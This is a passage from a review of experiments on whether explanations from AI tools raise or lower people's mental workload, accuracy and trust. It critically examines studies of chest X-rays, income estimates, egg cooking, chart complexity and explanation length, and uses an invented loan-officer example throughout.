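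The performance scale can be especially misleading when an AI is giving the advice, because it records how successful people think they were, and a persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation can make them feel very successful. If that moves the officer's rating from 30 to 10, her raw score drops by more than 3 points, and her frustration may well fall too. Overreliance would then show up as reduced workload. No questionnaire of this type can detect that, which is another reason to test people on cases where the AI is wrong.

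Babaei and colleagues propose a checklist for workload scores. Researchers should state what they mean by workload and why they are measuring it. They should name the questionnaire and report any changes to it, how participants filled it in, the number of points on each scale and whether the scales were weighted. They should decide in advance whether to analyse the total or the separate scales, and ideally publish the materials and raw data. They should also avoid tests that assume equal steps between ratings, although findings by Bolton and colleagues suggest that this assumption is less of a problem when comparing groups on single scales. In studies of AI explanations, readers also need to know the comparison condition, whether the same people saw both versions, and how many cases they had worked through before answering.

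The statement "The explanation had a mean TLX of 40" meets almost none of these requirements. For the invented loan tool, an interpretable result might be that 60 officers each rated the task on a web page, once after ten files with the answer alone and once after ten with the weighted factors, in random order. Their Raw TLX was 38 with the answer alone and 40 with the factors. Mental demand was 58 with the answer alone and 70 with the factors, and the other five scales did not change. The officers caught three in ten of the wrong recommendations with the answer alone and six in ten with the factors.

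## Experiments that compare explanations with none

Researchers have tested whether AI explanations add to mental workload by giving some people an explanation and others none, with conflicting results. In one experiment, highlighting part of an image lowered people's effort ratings from near the top of the scale to near the bottom. In others, explanations left workload unchanged or made people more stressed. One reason for the conflict is that some researchers take away only the explanation, while others also take away the AI's answer.

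### An early result from chest X-rays

*Impact of Explainable AI on Cognitive Load* (Herm, 2023) reports one of the first experiments to compare how much mental effort people use when given several types of AI explanation or none. Herm searched the literature and found only five earlier studies of the cognitive load of AI explanations, most of which tested a single type.

Herm recruited medical students through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the answers of 246 of them. Each student judged whether six chest X-rays, shown in random order, showed signs of Covid-19. One X-ray had no explanation, and the other five each had a different type of explanation. After each X-ray, the students rated their mental effort from 1 to 7. The explanations came from an image-recognition model that had been right about 96% of the time in earlier testing.

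| Explanation | Median effort | Correct | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 49% | 73 s |
| How the model works in general | 5 | 55% | 52 s |
| What change to the image would alter the result | 5 | 65% | 50 s |
| Similar X-rays | 4 | 68% | 60 s |
| Why the model did not give the other diagnosis | 3 | 81% | 39 s |
| Why it gave this one (the relevant area, outlined) | 2 | 87% | 35 s |

These effects are very large, but it isn't clear that the explanations caused them. Herm does not state whether the screen without an explanation showed the model's verdict. It probably didn't, because students got 120 of 246 X-rays right on that screen, about what they would have got by guessing. The model was so accurate that anyone copying its verdicts would have been right nearly every time.

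The screens with explanations probably revealed the model's verdict, at least to students who worked it out. There were only two options, so an explanation of why the model did not class an X-ray as healthy implies that the model classed it as infected. The "why" screen in Herm's published example outlines the relevant area without naming the diagnosis. But students who could only guess from a bare X-ray got 87% right with the outline, so it either showed them where to look or revealed the verdict.

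If the outline revealed the verdict, the effort ratings mostly reflect how easily students could extract the model's answer from each format. The experiment would then have compared AI advice with no AI advice. A loan officer who sees "Decline" with reasons would probably report less effort than one who has only the applicant's file, but so might an officer who sees only "Decline". Herm needed a screen showing the verdict alone to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the verdict.

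The ranking of the five types of explanation is also uncertain, because each was tested on its own pair of X-rays, one infected and one healthy, and each student saw only one of the pair. A physician reviewed whether the tasks were equally difficult, but with only two images per type, any remaining difference in difficulty would look like a difference between explanations.

Herm also reports a correlation of −0.86 between effort and accuracy, but this appears to be calculated across the seven points of the rating scale, not across students. Herm plots the percentage of correct answers at each level of effort, and the reported p-value of .024 is what a correlation of this size gives with seven data points. With all 1,476 judgements, it would have been far smaller. Averaging at each scale point removes nearly all the variation between people, so the averages can correlate strongly even if a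 student's rating is a poor guide to whether that student was right. The averages also combine all six screens. Bare X-rays produced high effort and low accuracy, and the "why" screens produced low effort and high accuracy, so the correlation would appear even if effort had no influence on accuracy.

Herm did not measure trust or reliance. He suspected that the simplest explanations encouraged overreliance, but left it to later research to test whether people notice when the model is wrong.

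### Separating the answer from the explanation

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested a 2023 proposal that AI tools should stop making recommendations and instead offer evidence for and against each option, which users can look at if they want to. Kornowicz split 375 people in Germany into five groups, one of which saw only the AI's answer. Each person read 20 facts about each of four individuals, such as age, education and part-time work, and estimated the probability that the individual earned more than the median income. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates.

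The AI was a simple statistical model. Its evidence was a chart and a text showing which facts raised the estimate and which lowered it, much like the weighted factors on the loan officer's screen. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX once, after the fourth estimate. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the estimated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Perfect estimates score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

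| What participants saw | Workload (0–100) | Time per estimate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 26.4 | 41 s | 0.200 |
| The AI's estimate | 27.5 | 41 s | 0.173 |
| Evidence | 29.2 | 56 s | 0.185 |
| The AI's estimate and evidence | 27.0 | 57 s | 0.201 |
| Evidence on request | 28.0 | 52 s | 0.230 |

Only the differences in time were statistically significant. All three groups with evidence were slower than the two without. The second group shows that the evidence caused the delay, because the AI's estimate by itself added no time. If Kornowicz had compared only the first and fourth groups, he would have found that explained AI advice slows people down by 16 seconds, but not whether the advice or the explanation was responsible.

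Workload did not rise even though people took longer. Kornowicz suggests that the extra seconds were too few to make a noticeable difference over only four cases. People with AI may also have thought less about the individual and spent the saved effort on the evidence. When participants described how they had made their estimates, those without AI mentioned 3.1 facts on average, and those with both the AI's estimate and the evidence mentioned 1.9. However, people with AI also had something else to write about.

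The explanation did not improve accuracy either. The AI scored 0.178 on these cases, only slightly better than the 0.200 people scored without help (lower is better), so they had little to learn from it.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, also made both comparisons, this time for loan approvals. Their 288 participants worked under six conditions: no AI, an AI prediction without an explanation, and a prediction explained by similar cases, weighted factors, rules or a counterfactual. Participants rated the counterfactuals less understandable than the other explanations, but counterfactuals improved accuracy, lowered cognitive load and increased reliance on the AI, particularly when its prediction was correct. CG3HCI's *New UMUAI Paper*, the researchers' own summary, adds that weighted factors did not improve accuracy.

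The counterfactual explanation reduced people's load even though they found it the hardest to understand. One possible reason is that it describes a single change, so people can act on it without understanding how the model works. They may also have checked less. A bank would want its officers to rely more on correct predictions, but not if their load fell because they had stopped looking for errors. People also relied on the AI more and reported less load when its stated confidence was high. Load did not differ significantly between people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't.

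### When the explanation always comes second

Some researchers give everyone the AI's answer alone first and add the explanation later. Comparing each person with themselves makes small changes in workload easier to detect. But because the explanation always comes second, any effect it has is mixed up with the effect of practice.

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025) had 213 people operate a simulated egg cooker. An AI recommended values for six settings using Bayesian optimisation, a method that searches for good settings by trying some, modelling the results and choosing what to try next. The recommended values were slightly off, and participants had up to five attempts per egg to correct them and produce a perfect soft-boiled egg. For the first three eggs, they saw only the recommended values. For the next three, they also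 saw an explanation of which settings to adjust and within what range, as a bar chart, a list of rules or a short text.

In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, participants cooked 54% of the eggs perfectly with an explanation and 29% without one. With an explanation, average mental demand fell from 65 to 59 and effort from 64 to 58, but the overall workload score (Raw TLX) barely changed, from 44.8 to 44.1. The researchers conclude that explanations help without adding to workload.

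The flat total is an artefact of the scoring. On the NASA-TLX, good performance should count as a low number. Chakraborty and colleagues treat higher performance ratings as better, and these rose from 37.4 to 54.4, but they average them into the total without reversing them. Participants' growing sense of success therefore counted as extra workload and cancelled out the improvements on other scales. With the performance scale reversed, the totals are:

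- Without an explanation: (64.8 + 22.1 + 31.0 + 62.6 + 64.3 + 49.3) / 6 = 49.0
- With an explanation: (58.6 + 22.5 + 29.5 + 45.6 + 57.7 + 41.6) / 6 = 42.6

So overall workload fell by about 6 points, and nearly half of that fall came from people feeling more successful.

The explanations also contained much of the solution. For the ostrich egg, the AI recommended a starting temperature of 32°C when the correct value was 34°C, and the explanation gave a range of 32 to 34°C. It also gave narrow ranges for the other two settings that needed changing, and both included the correct value. The experiment is a fair test of whether such hints are useful, but its results are a poor guide to explanations that give reasons for an answer without improving it.

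Practice may also have affected the results, because nobody did the second set of eggs without an explanation. Participants had a training egg first, and the researchers varied the eggs so that settings from one would not work for another. Practice alone seems unlikely to have nearly doubled the success rate, but it could easily account for a 6-point fall in mental demand.

Total scores on a trust questionnaire rose from 58.6 to 61.2, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants also felt that they understood the recommendations and the egg cooker better, although nobody tested whether they did. Chakraborty and colleagues report no evidence of overreliance, noting that in successful attempts 44% of participants had tried values outside the advised ranges. But the explanations were always truthful, so overreliance was unlikely to appear in this experiment.

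The title's claim that format does not matter is also too strong. With 71 users per format and a standard deviation of nearly 30 in mental demand ratings, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a 10-point difference between two formats.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) also used a fixed order in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They asked 28 American clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians first worked alone, then with the AI's diagnosis. The next three stages added the probability of each diagnosis, then the location of the suspected tumour, and finally areas of high and low confidence within that location. Each stage had ten images, and the AI's overall accuracy was 81%.

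After each stage, the clinicians rated mental demand and stress on five-point scales. Mental demand was 0.04, 0.18 and 0.11 points lower in the three stages with more information than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and none of these differences was close to statistically significant. Stress was 0.21, 0.39 and 0.21 points higher, and only the 0.39-point increase, for tumour location, was significant (p = .015). One significant result among six comparisons is weak evidence, particularly since stress was lower again in the last stage, which added more detail. Mental demand in that last stage was 0.07 points higher than in the stage before but still lower than with the diagnosis alone, yet Rezaeian and colleagues write that the most detailed stage increased mental demand.

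The researchers analysed trust and accuracy only by how confident the AI appeared, not by type of explanation. Trust was 0.16 points lower when the AI gave its diagnosis a probability below 90% than when it showed no probabilities. They write in their abstract that high confidence substantially increased trust, but the increase was 0.10 points and not significant. They also blame overreliance for a drop in accuracy when the AI was highly confident, but that drop was only 1.5 percentage points. Their table marks it as significant but not the larger drop of 8.7 points at low confidence, which suggests a misprint.

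### Easy and hard tasks

How much workload an AI saves also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) gave 134 managers in manufacturing and related industries the same simulated factory data through either a chatbot or a dashboard. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, while the dashboard had charts and filters but no AI. The experiment therefore compares AI assistance with none and can't isolate the effect of explanations. It is still relevant because managers used the chatbot's text, as people use many written explanations, to avoid picking out and combining the facts themselves.

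The managers all did three tasks, from easiest to hardest, and filled in the NASA-TLX after each. The easiest task was finding the day with the lowest consumption. Managers with the chatbot took 81 seconds on it and scored 93%, while those with the dashboard took 118 seconds and scored 86%. On the hardest task, the chatbot group took 380 seconds and scored 47%, while the dashboard group took 339 seconds and scored 50%, but both differences could be due to chance. Across all three tasks, neither group was reliably more accurate or faster.

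Workload was lower with the chatbot on every task, but the gap shrank from 1.74 units to 0.78 on the hardest task. (A unit is one standard deviation of the variation in ratings that the statistical model doesn't explain.) By Figliè and colleagues' estimate, the advantage remained even on the hardest task, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 1.26, although they write in their discussion that it disappeared on harder tasks.

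They attribute the narrowing gap to the format. A chatbot's answers arrive one after another, so users have to remember or reread the earlier ones, whereas a dashboard keeps many facts in view at once. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so dashboard users may also have caught up as they learned the layout. If the format is the main reason and the same applies to explanations, written reasons would save a loan officer the most effort on simple files, where she least needs help.

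Managers were no more willing to act on the chatbot's output alone than on the dashboard's, even though the chatbot involved less workload. They were more willing to rely on the chatbot if they could first verify its output with another tool. These were stated intentions, and the experiment did not measure how often people followed wrong answers.

### Operators and teammates

Human factors researchers ask a similar question about transparency, meaning how much an automated system reveals to its operator about what it is doing and why. A widely used model from 2014 separates information about the system's goals, its reasons, and the predicted result of accepting its advice. Studies usually measure workload, performance and situation awareness (how well operators know what is going on around them).

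van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, systematically reviewed experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Their review first appeared online in 2022. Reviews in this field find that showing the rationale behind automated advice can help people use it more accurately, generally without a cost in perceived workload or decision time.

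In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*). Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in collision avoidance affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload.

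These results are more encouraging than most of those from AI explanations, perhaps because the operators would otherwise have to work out the system's reasons themselves. A navigator responsible for a ship has to understand why the system has planned a turn, so displaying the reason saves work. Participants in an online experiment can simply accept the AI's answer, so reading the reasons is extra work for them.

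In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*, Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested transparency in a game with an AI teammate. Each of 279 people moved a worker toward a station while the AI tried to infer the station and fetch the right tool. One group could always see which stations the AI still considered possible, a second could see them by pressing a button, and a third could not see them. The groups did not differ significantly in moves needed, satisfaction or total NASA-TLX scores. In written comments, people who could see the AI's guesses were more likely to describe trying to steer it, but this did not improve their results.

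### Why the results conflict

| Study | Compared with | Workload | Accuracy or success | Trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herm | Probably no AI | Median effort 6 → 2 (of 7) with "why" explanations | 49% → 87% | Not measured |
| Kornowicz | No AI, and the AI's estimate alone | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not measured |
| Cau and Spano | No AI, and the AI's prediction alone | Lower with counterfactuals, particularly when the AI was right | Higher with counterfactuals, no gain with weighted factors | More reliance with counterfactuals, particularly when the AI was right |
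| Chakraborty and colleagues | The AI's settings alone | Mental demand 65 → 59; total 49 → 43 when scored correctly | 29% → 54% | Trust score 58.6 → 61.2 |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | The AI's diagnosis alone | Mental demand unchanged, stress higher in one of three stages | Not analysed by explanation | Not analysed by explanation |
| Figliè and colleagues | A dashboard without AI | Lower with the chatbot, less so on harder tasks | 76% with the chatbot, 73% without (not significant) | No difference in willingness to rely on the output alone |
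| Amitai and colleagues | The same AI teammate, with its guesses hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference | Trust not measured |

Workload fell most clearly in experiments where one group had help that the other lacked. Herm's explanations probably revealed a verdict, the egg explanations narrowed the search, and the chatbot looked up information. When Kornowicz, Rezaeian and Amitai added information to an otherwise identical AI, workload hardly changed. Counterfactuals for loans may be an exception. The pattern rests on few studies with very different tasks, but it is what one would expect if an answer saves people work and the reasons behind it give them more to read.

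The results also depend on which scales a study reports. If Rezaeian and colleagues had averaged their two ratings, the fall of 0.18 in mental demand and the rise of 0.39 in stress at the tumour-location stage would have become a rise of 0.11, which would probably have seemed negligible. In the egg experiment, the total hid a fall on several scales at once. A study that reports only a total can therefore appear to contradict one that reports mental demand, even if people's experience was the same in both.

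### What a non-significant difference leaves open

A non-significant difference in workload doesn't show that an explanation has no effect on workload, or even that the effect is small. A high p-value shows only that a difference of this size could easily arise by chance if the explanation had no effect. Researchers often take it to mean that the explanation adds no workload. Amitai and colleagues, for example, conclude from a p-value of .235 that seeing the AI's guesses did not impose an additional burden, although they allow that there may have been brief spikes in workload.

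In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw evidence with the AI's estimate had an average workload 0.5 points lower than those who saw the estimate alone, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points lower to 3 points higher. If reading the evidence affected only mental demand, a 3-point rise in the average would mean an 18-point rise on that scale, which the experiment can't rule out.

To show that an explanation adds almost no mental workload, researchers would have to decide in advance how large an increase would matter and then test whether the true increase is smaller. If they chose 2 points on the total score, and scores varied as much as Kornowicz's, they would need about 450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase that large, assuming the explanation truly has no effect. Kornowicz had about 80 in each of these two groups. Experiments in which the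 same people rate both versions need far fewer people, provided that half of them see the explanation first.

Average ratings can also understate the workload of reading an explanation, because some people skip it. In the group that could open the evidence on request, 57 of 91 people looked at both sides for all four individuals. The other 34 skipped at least some of it, and their ratings pull down the group's average.

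An explanation can slow people down without making them rate the task as harder. In Kornowicz's experiment, evidence added 16 seconds to each estimate, which he could dismiss as minor over four cases. The same delay would add almost 11 minutes for a loan officer with forty files to review.

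## Experiments that vary how much is explained

Researchers can test whether people understand less when they have less to read by keeping the task the same, giving everyone an explanation of the AI, and changing only the explanation's size or complexity. They have done this with rules, charts and written reasons. The results give little support to the common advice to keep explanations short. Some short explanations require more work from the reader than longer ones, and simpler charts can make people worse at answering questions about the AI.

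### Which additions slow readers down

*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reports an early experiment on how much time different kinds of complexity add. The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and analysed responses from the 367 who got a set of practice questions right and did not stop for minutes at a time. Participants read rules that supposedly described which meals or medicines suited a particular alien, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. They then predicted the AI's recommendation, checked a recommendation, or worked out whether a change in the alien's circumstances would alter it.

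Each extra line of rules added about 1 second to the time readers took to answer correctly. Each new concept, a combination of conditions that the rules relied on, added about 6 seconds. Repeating a condition in more of the rules had no clear effect. This fits cognitive load theory's emphasis on interacting elements, since readers have to work out a concept and remember the result while they read on.

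Participants took 8 to 13 seconds longer to answer when the rules defined a concept once and then used its name than when the rules spelled out the conditions each time. The definitions added three lines on average, which at about a second per line explains only part of the delay. Participants also met a different alien in every question, so they had little chance to get used to a name. A bank that replaced "debt above 40% of income and a late payment on file" with "Tier 2 risk" would shorten its rules but might still slow its loan officers down, at least until they learned the label.

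None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably slowed down until they felt sure. An officer with forty files to clear might instead keep up her speed and make more mistakes. Participants rated longer rules and rules with more concepts as harder to use, which matches how long they took. Lage and colleagues did not measure trust.

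### Counting chunks in a chart

A year later, Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, in *COGAM* (2020), turned this kind of counting into a method for designing charts. It applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each factor, as the loan tool does:

Prediction = starting value + f₁(factor 1) + f₂(factor 2) + …

In a generalized additive model (GAM), each factor's contribution to the prediction can follow a curve, and the explanation is a grid of line graphs, one per factor. A sparse linear model omits minor factors and uses a straight line for each of the others. One number describes each line, so the whole explanation fits in a single bar chart. GAMs are usually more accurate, but the bar chart is quicker to read. COGAM (Cognitive-GAM) combines the two kinds of model.

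The method estimates load by counting "visual chunks". Earlier research on graphs suggests that people take in a line as one piece until it changes direction, so a curve has one more chunk than it has turning points. A straight line in its own graph counts as α chunks, and a bar, drawn as a "lollipop" (a thin line with a dot at the end), counts as β. Factors that the chart omits count as zero.

Load = chunks in all curves + α × straight-line graphs + β × lollipops

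A program then fits many versions of the model. It drops the factors that predict least, straightens the curves that are already closest to a straight line, and smooths the rest. The designer picks a version based on its load and accuracy. Abdul and colleagues tried this on four datasets. In two, some versions were about as accurate as the full set of curves, with a load as low as the bar chart's. In the third, the designer would have to compromise between load and accuracy. In the fourth, the bar chart was slightly more accurate than the curves, so no trade-off was needed.

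To find α and β, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied one of 27 charts with 4, 8 or 12 factors. Participants had to memorise the chart, knowing that it would disappear. The times gave this formula, with further terms for age and for how well people remembered the chart:

log(reading time) = 0.039 × curve chunks + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.048 × lollipops + …

If these are natural logarithms, a chunk adds about 4% to reading time, a straight-line graph 7% and a lollipop 5%. Dividing the graph and lollipop weights by the weight of a chunk gives α = 1.8 and β = 1.2. The paper gives β as 0.686, which looks like the weight of a lollipop relative to a straight-line graph. A lollipop adds less load than a straight-line graph with either value, but the error matters for a gentle curve with no turning points, which counts as one chunk. Turning that curve into a lollipop lowers the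 load if β is 0.686 and raises it if β is 1.2.

A more serious problem is that COGAM smooths curves on the assumption that a wiggly curve takes longer to read than a smooth one, but the data show only that people need longer for more curves. The original formula had separate weights for the number of curves (0.385) and the number of chunks in them (−0.073). The negative weight means that, for a given number of curves, more turning points went with shorter reading times. Abdul and colleagues merged the two weights because the charts had nearly the same number of chunks per curve throughout, so the experiment could hardly separate the effects.

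### Straightening one curve

Suppose the bank replaces its simple points tool with one that uses curves. The curve for debt has one turning point (2 chunks), the one for savings has two (3 chunks), and the one for years with one employer has three (4 chunks). Late payments have a straight line, shown as a lollipop (1.2 chunks). The designer wants to simplify the curve for years with one employer. The accuracy figures are invented, and the times follow from the formula above.

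| Change to the curve | Load | Reading time | Accuracy (share of variation explained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 + 3 + 4 + 1.2 = 10.2 | – | 80% |
| Smooth it to one turning point | 2 + 3 + 2 + 1.2 = 8.2 | 8% less | 79% |
| Straighten it into a lollipop | 2 + 3 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 7.4 | 10% less | 76% |
| Remove it | 2 + 3 + 1.2 = 6.2 | 14% less | 70% |

The savings are modest. If the original chart takes two minutes to study, straightening the curve saves about 12 seconds.

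The shape of the curve determines what the reader loses. Suppose it climbs steeply over the first five years and then only wobbles. The wobbles may be noise in the data, in which case smoothing removes clutter. But straightening the curve also removes the levelling-off, which is real. A straight line gives going from one year to three the same effect as going from eighteen to twenty, so an officer who wants to know whether two more years in the job would have changed a recent starter's result would get too small a number.

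### Faster to read and worse to use

In their main experiment, Abdul and colleagues showed people one of three charts explaining predictions of house prices in Boston: the full curves, the bars, or a COGAM mixture. They chose a mixture that was nearly as accurate as the curves and had nearly as low a mental load as the bars. Of the 1,858 people who tried to take part, 398 passed a chart-reading test, though the three groups reported in the paper total only 381.

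People read the mixture as quickly as the bars, and both more quickly than the curves. They also reproduced the mixture and the bars better from memory. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly. The researchers did not measure trust. They then showed the chart again and asked how much the price would change if a factor rose or fell by a given amount. People with the curves answered most accurately, followed by people with the mixture and then people with the bars.

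So the chart with the highest load also gave the best understanding. Abdul and colleagues nevertheless conclude that explanations with lower cognitive load help people form more accurate mental models. The support for this comes mainly from the memory task, which compared people's drawings with the chart they had seen. A simple chart is easier to reproduce whether or not it contains what the reader needs. (The paper also contradicts itself on how easy people found the charts. Its statistics put the curves last, its summary the bars.)

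The curves may have done better partly because people could read an answer straight off the line. With bars they had to multiply, and one participant complained that the multipliers "relied on me doing a large portion of the math". Although the bars took less time to read, they took more work to use, which a measure of reading alone would miss.

### What reading time can stand for

Reading time is easy to record, and in this experiment it showed a difference that the effort ratings did not. It is a good measure of how much working time an explanation takes, but a less reliable measure of cognitive load. In Kornowicz's income experiment, evidence slowed people down but did not significantly raise their workload ratings.

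Longer texts also take more time to read, regardless of difficulty. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs about 11 seconds for 42 words and 38 seconds for 150. To find out whether one text is harder than another, researchers have to match the texts for length or at least compare the time per word.

A short reading time can mean that someone understood the explanation or gave up on it. To address this, Lage and colleagues timed only correct answers, and Abdul and colleagues warned people that the chart would disappear. These precautions make reading time a better measure of the effort needed to read properly, but a worse guide to how people treat an explanation they are free to skip. Leaving out wrong answers also biases the results, because it excludes the readers who found the explanation too difficult.

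Much of the variation in reading time has nothing to do with the explanation. Abdul and colleagues' formula accounted for only 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time, even though it included age and memory. One person's reading time is therefore weak evidence about a chart. Reading time also doesn't measure what the reader understood.

### Leaving out what the reader needs

As early as 2013, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues argued against oversimplifying explanations in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right*. They gave 17 people up to eight song recommendations each, with paper sheets explaining how an AI had chosen them. The sheets varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the AI) and completeness (how much of the AI they covered). The AI combined 100 decision trees, each a sequence of tests on features such as tempo and loudness. The soundest sheets showed some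 of these trees, while the least sound replaced them all with one rule about one feature.

People with the fullest sheets had three of the four highest scores for understanding, and most people with the medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest sheets to overwhelm people and the medium version to work best. Trust was also highest with the fullest sheets. The three lowest trust ratings came from people whose sheets covered the whole system but oversimplified its reasoning. One of them could not see why the AI kept using loudness.

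Kulesza and colleagues estimated the workload of reading explanations from three NASA-TLX scales (mental demand, effort and frustration). Their abstract reports more mental demand when the explanations were very unsound, while their detailed results associate the highest workload with explanation sheets that were truthful but left a lot out. The fullest sheets did not have the highest workload in either account.

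These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people. The understanding score was also biased towards complete sheets. It counted correct statements about the system minus incorrect ones, and the complete sheets contained more correct statements to repeat. Each participant also spent up to two hours with a researcher who asked about every song, which is far more attention than most people would give a playlist.

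A recent and much larger experiment supports the same point. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *CoAX*, had 335 people predict how an AI would classify wines, forests or people's incomes from five attributes. Some saw bars showing how strongly each attribute pushed the AI towards one label or the other. Others saw a simpler chart without directions, which showed only the evidence for the AI's answer. On the loan officer's screen, this chart would list 14 for debt and 9 for late payments, without minus signs, and omit the steady job and the savings. A third group saw no explanation.

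In a preliminary study, 20 students thought aloud while they did the task. Everyone who used the bars with directions roughly added them up. With the simpler bars, some tried to work out the directions from earlier examples, some looked for past cases that resembled the current one on the most important attributes, and some mistakenly matched patterns in the bars while ignoring the attributes' actual values. In the main experiment, people predicted the AI's answers marginally better with bars that showed directions than with bars that didn't. Those who saw directions also did significantly better than people given no explanation, though the details varied between datasets. Rawshan and colleagues did not measure workload or trust.

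The simpler bars give people less to read, but people have to work out the directions themselves, much as they had to do the multiplication with Abdul's bars. To tell clutter from necessary information, a designer has to ask what the reader needs to do with the explanation. If the officer has to check a recommendation, a paragraph that repeats the factor list is clutter, but she needs the minus signs and the pass mark, which take up much less space.

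### Visible details and missed errors

Even accurate, relevant detail can do harm if it distracts from something more important. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple AI model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted price.

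In the first experiment, which had 1,250 participants, the model was presented as using either two of the facts or all eight. For each version, one group could see how the model weighted the facts and another saw only its prediction, making four groups. A fifth group had no model. Participants saw ten ordinary apartments, then two odd ones, such as a 726-square-foot flat with three bathrooms, for which the model predicted far too high a price.

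People who could see the workings of the two-fact model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people given an eight-fact model with hidden workings. People who could see the model's workings were worse at correcting its mistakes on the two odd apartments. The second experiment replicated these results with lower, more typical US prices.

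In the third experiment, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see its workings were no worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons why the earlier experiments had a different result. Seeing the workings may have distracted people from the apartment itself. Alternatively, people in those experiments had first guessed the model's prediction, and those who guessed well may have stuck too closely to that high number.

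The fourth experiment dropped the guessing step, and showing the workings still led people to miss errors, which counts against the second reason. The effect disappeared when the researchers added a message saying that the apartment was unusual. People who saw this message did better despite having more to read, because it showed them where to look.

The evidence for overload is indirect, because the researchers inferred it from the pattern of errors and did not measure workload. A later, unplanned analysis found that people who saw the workings of the eight-fact model did worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices, which would fit either overload or boredom. The overload account still rests on conjecture, a complaint that Rawshan and colleagues make about most accounts of why explanations fail.

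### How long written reasons should be

Designers can change the length of written reasons without changing their format, and language models can write them at any requested length. In *Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025), an AI advised people who were choosing between routes and gave its reasons in Japanese. Reasons of 100 or 300 characters raised trust and acceptance compared with no reasons, with no significant difference between the two lengths. In a second experiment, people accepted the advice more often when the reasons had 300 or 1,000 characters than when they had 50, but trust did not change with length.

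Maehigashi and Yamada conclude that explanations longer than about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words, bring no further benefit. The exact threshold is doubtful because they report no significant difference between 100 characters and the longer versions, but also none between 50 and 100 characters. The choice of route was also a matter of taste, so higher acceptance was neither right nor wrong.

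Extra length looks more harmful when answers can be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read a language model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. In the part of the study that varied length, 179 people saw explanations of three lengths, each worded to express low, medium or high certainty. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the extra length did not improve accuracy.

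People had no good reason to be more confident in answers with longer explanations, because the model picked its answer first and then wrote an explanation to the requested length. When the researchers matched a few words about certainty to the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now several generations old, but how people respond to length may have changed less. The researchers did not measure workload.

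Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested whether length affects people's ability to catch errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions, each with reasoning and a conclusion from GPT-5, and asked whether the AI's response was correct. The responses had 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into short, medium and long. Seven contained errors. These are the estimated percentages of correct judgements, with 95% confidence intervals:

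| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 25% (13–42) | 54% (36–71) | 31% (17–49) |
| AI right | 71% (53–85) | 81% (72–88) | 80% (54–93) |

People caught 54% of errors in medium responses, about what they would get by guessing at random. They did worse with short and long responses, presumably because the AI misled them. The advantage of medium length is also uncertain. Each question came with only one response, and only seven responses were wrong, which left two or three wrong responses per length. The questions in one group may have been easier to judge. Adjusting for differences between questions, as Friedman and colleagues did, can't fully solve this when each question appears at only one length.

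The errors were also unusual because the researchers left the AI's reasoning intact and changed only the conclusion, so a careful reader could notice the mismatch. Mistakes within the reasoning might be harder to find, especially in a longer text. Friedman and colleagues did not measure reading time, workload or trust, so even if medium length does help, their experiment can't show whether workload is the reason.

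Another way to shorten an explanation is to answer a narrower question. *Contrastive* explanations give the reasons the AI did one thing instead of another, and leave out reasons that apply equally to both. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches its own staff card on the way to get coffee from the office kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that the agent wanted kitchen coffee and that a colleague with a better coffee machine was out. Explaining why it didn't borrow somebody else's card takes only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

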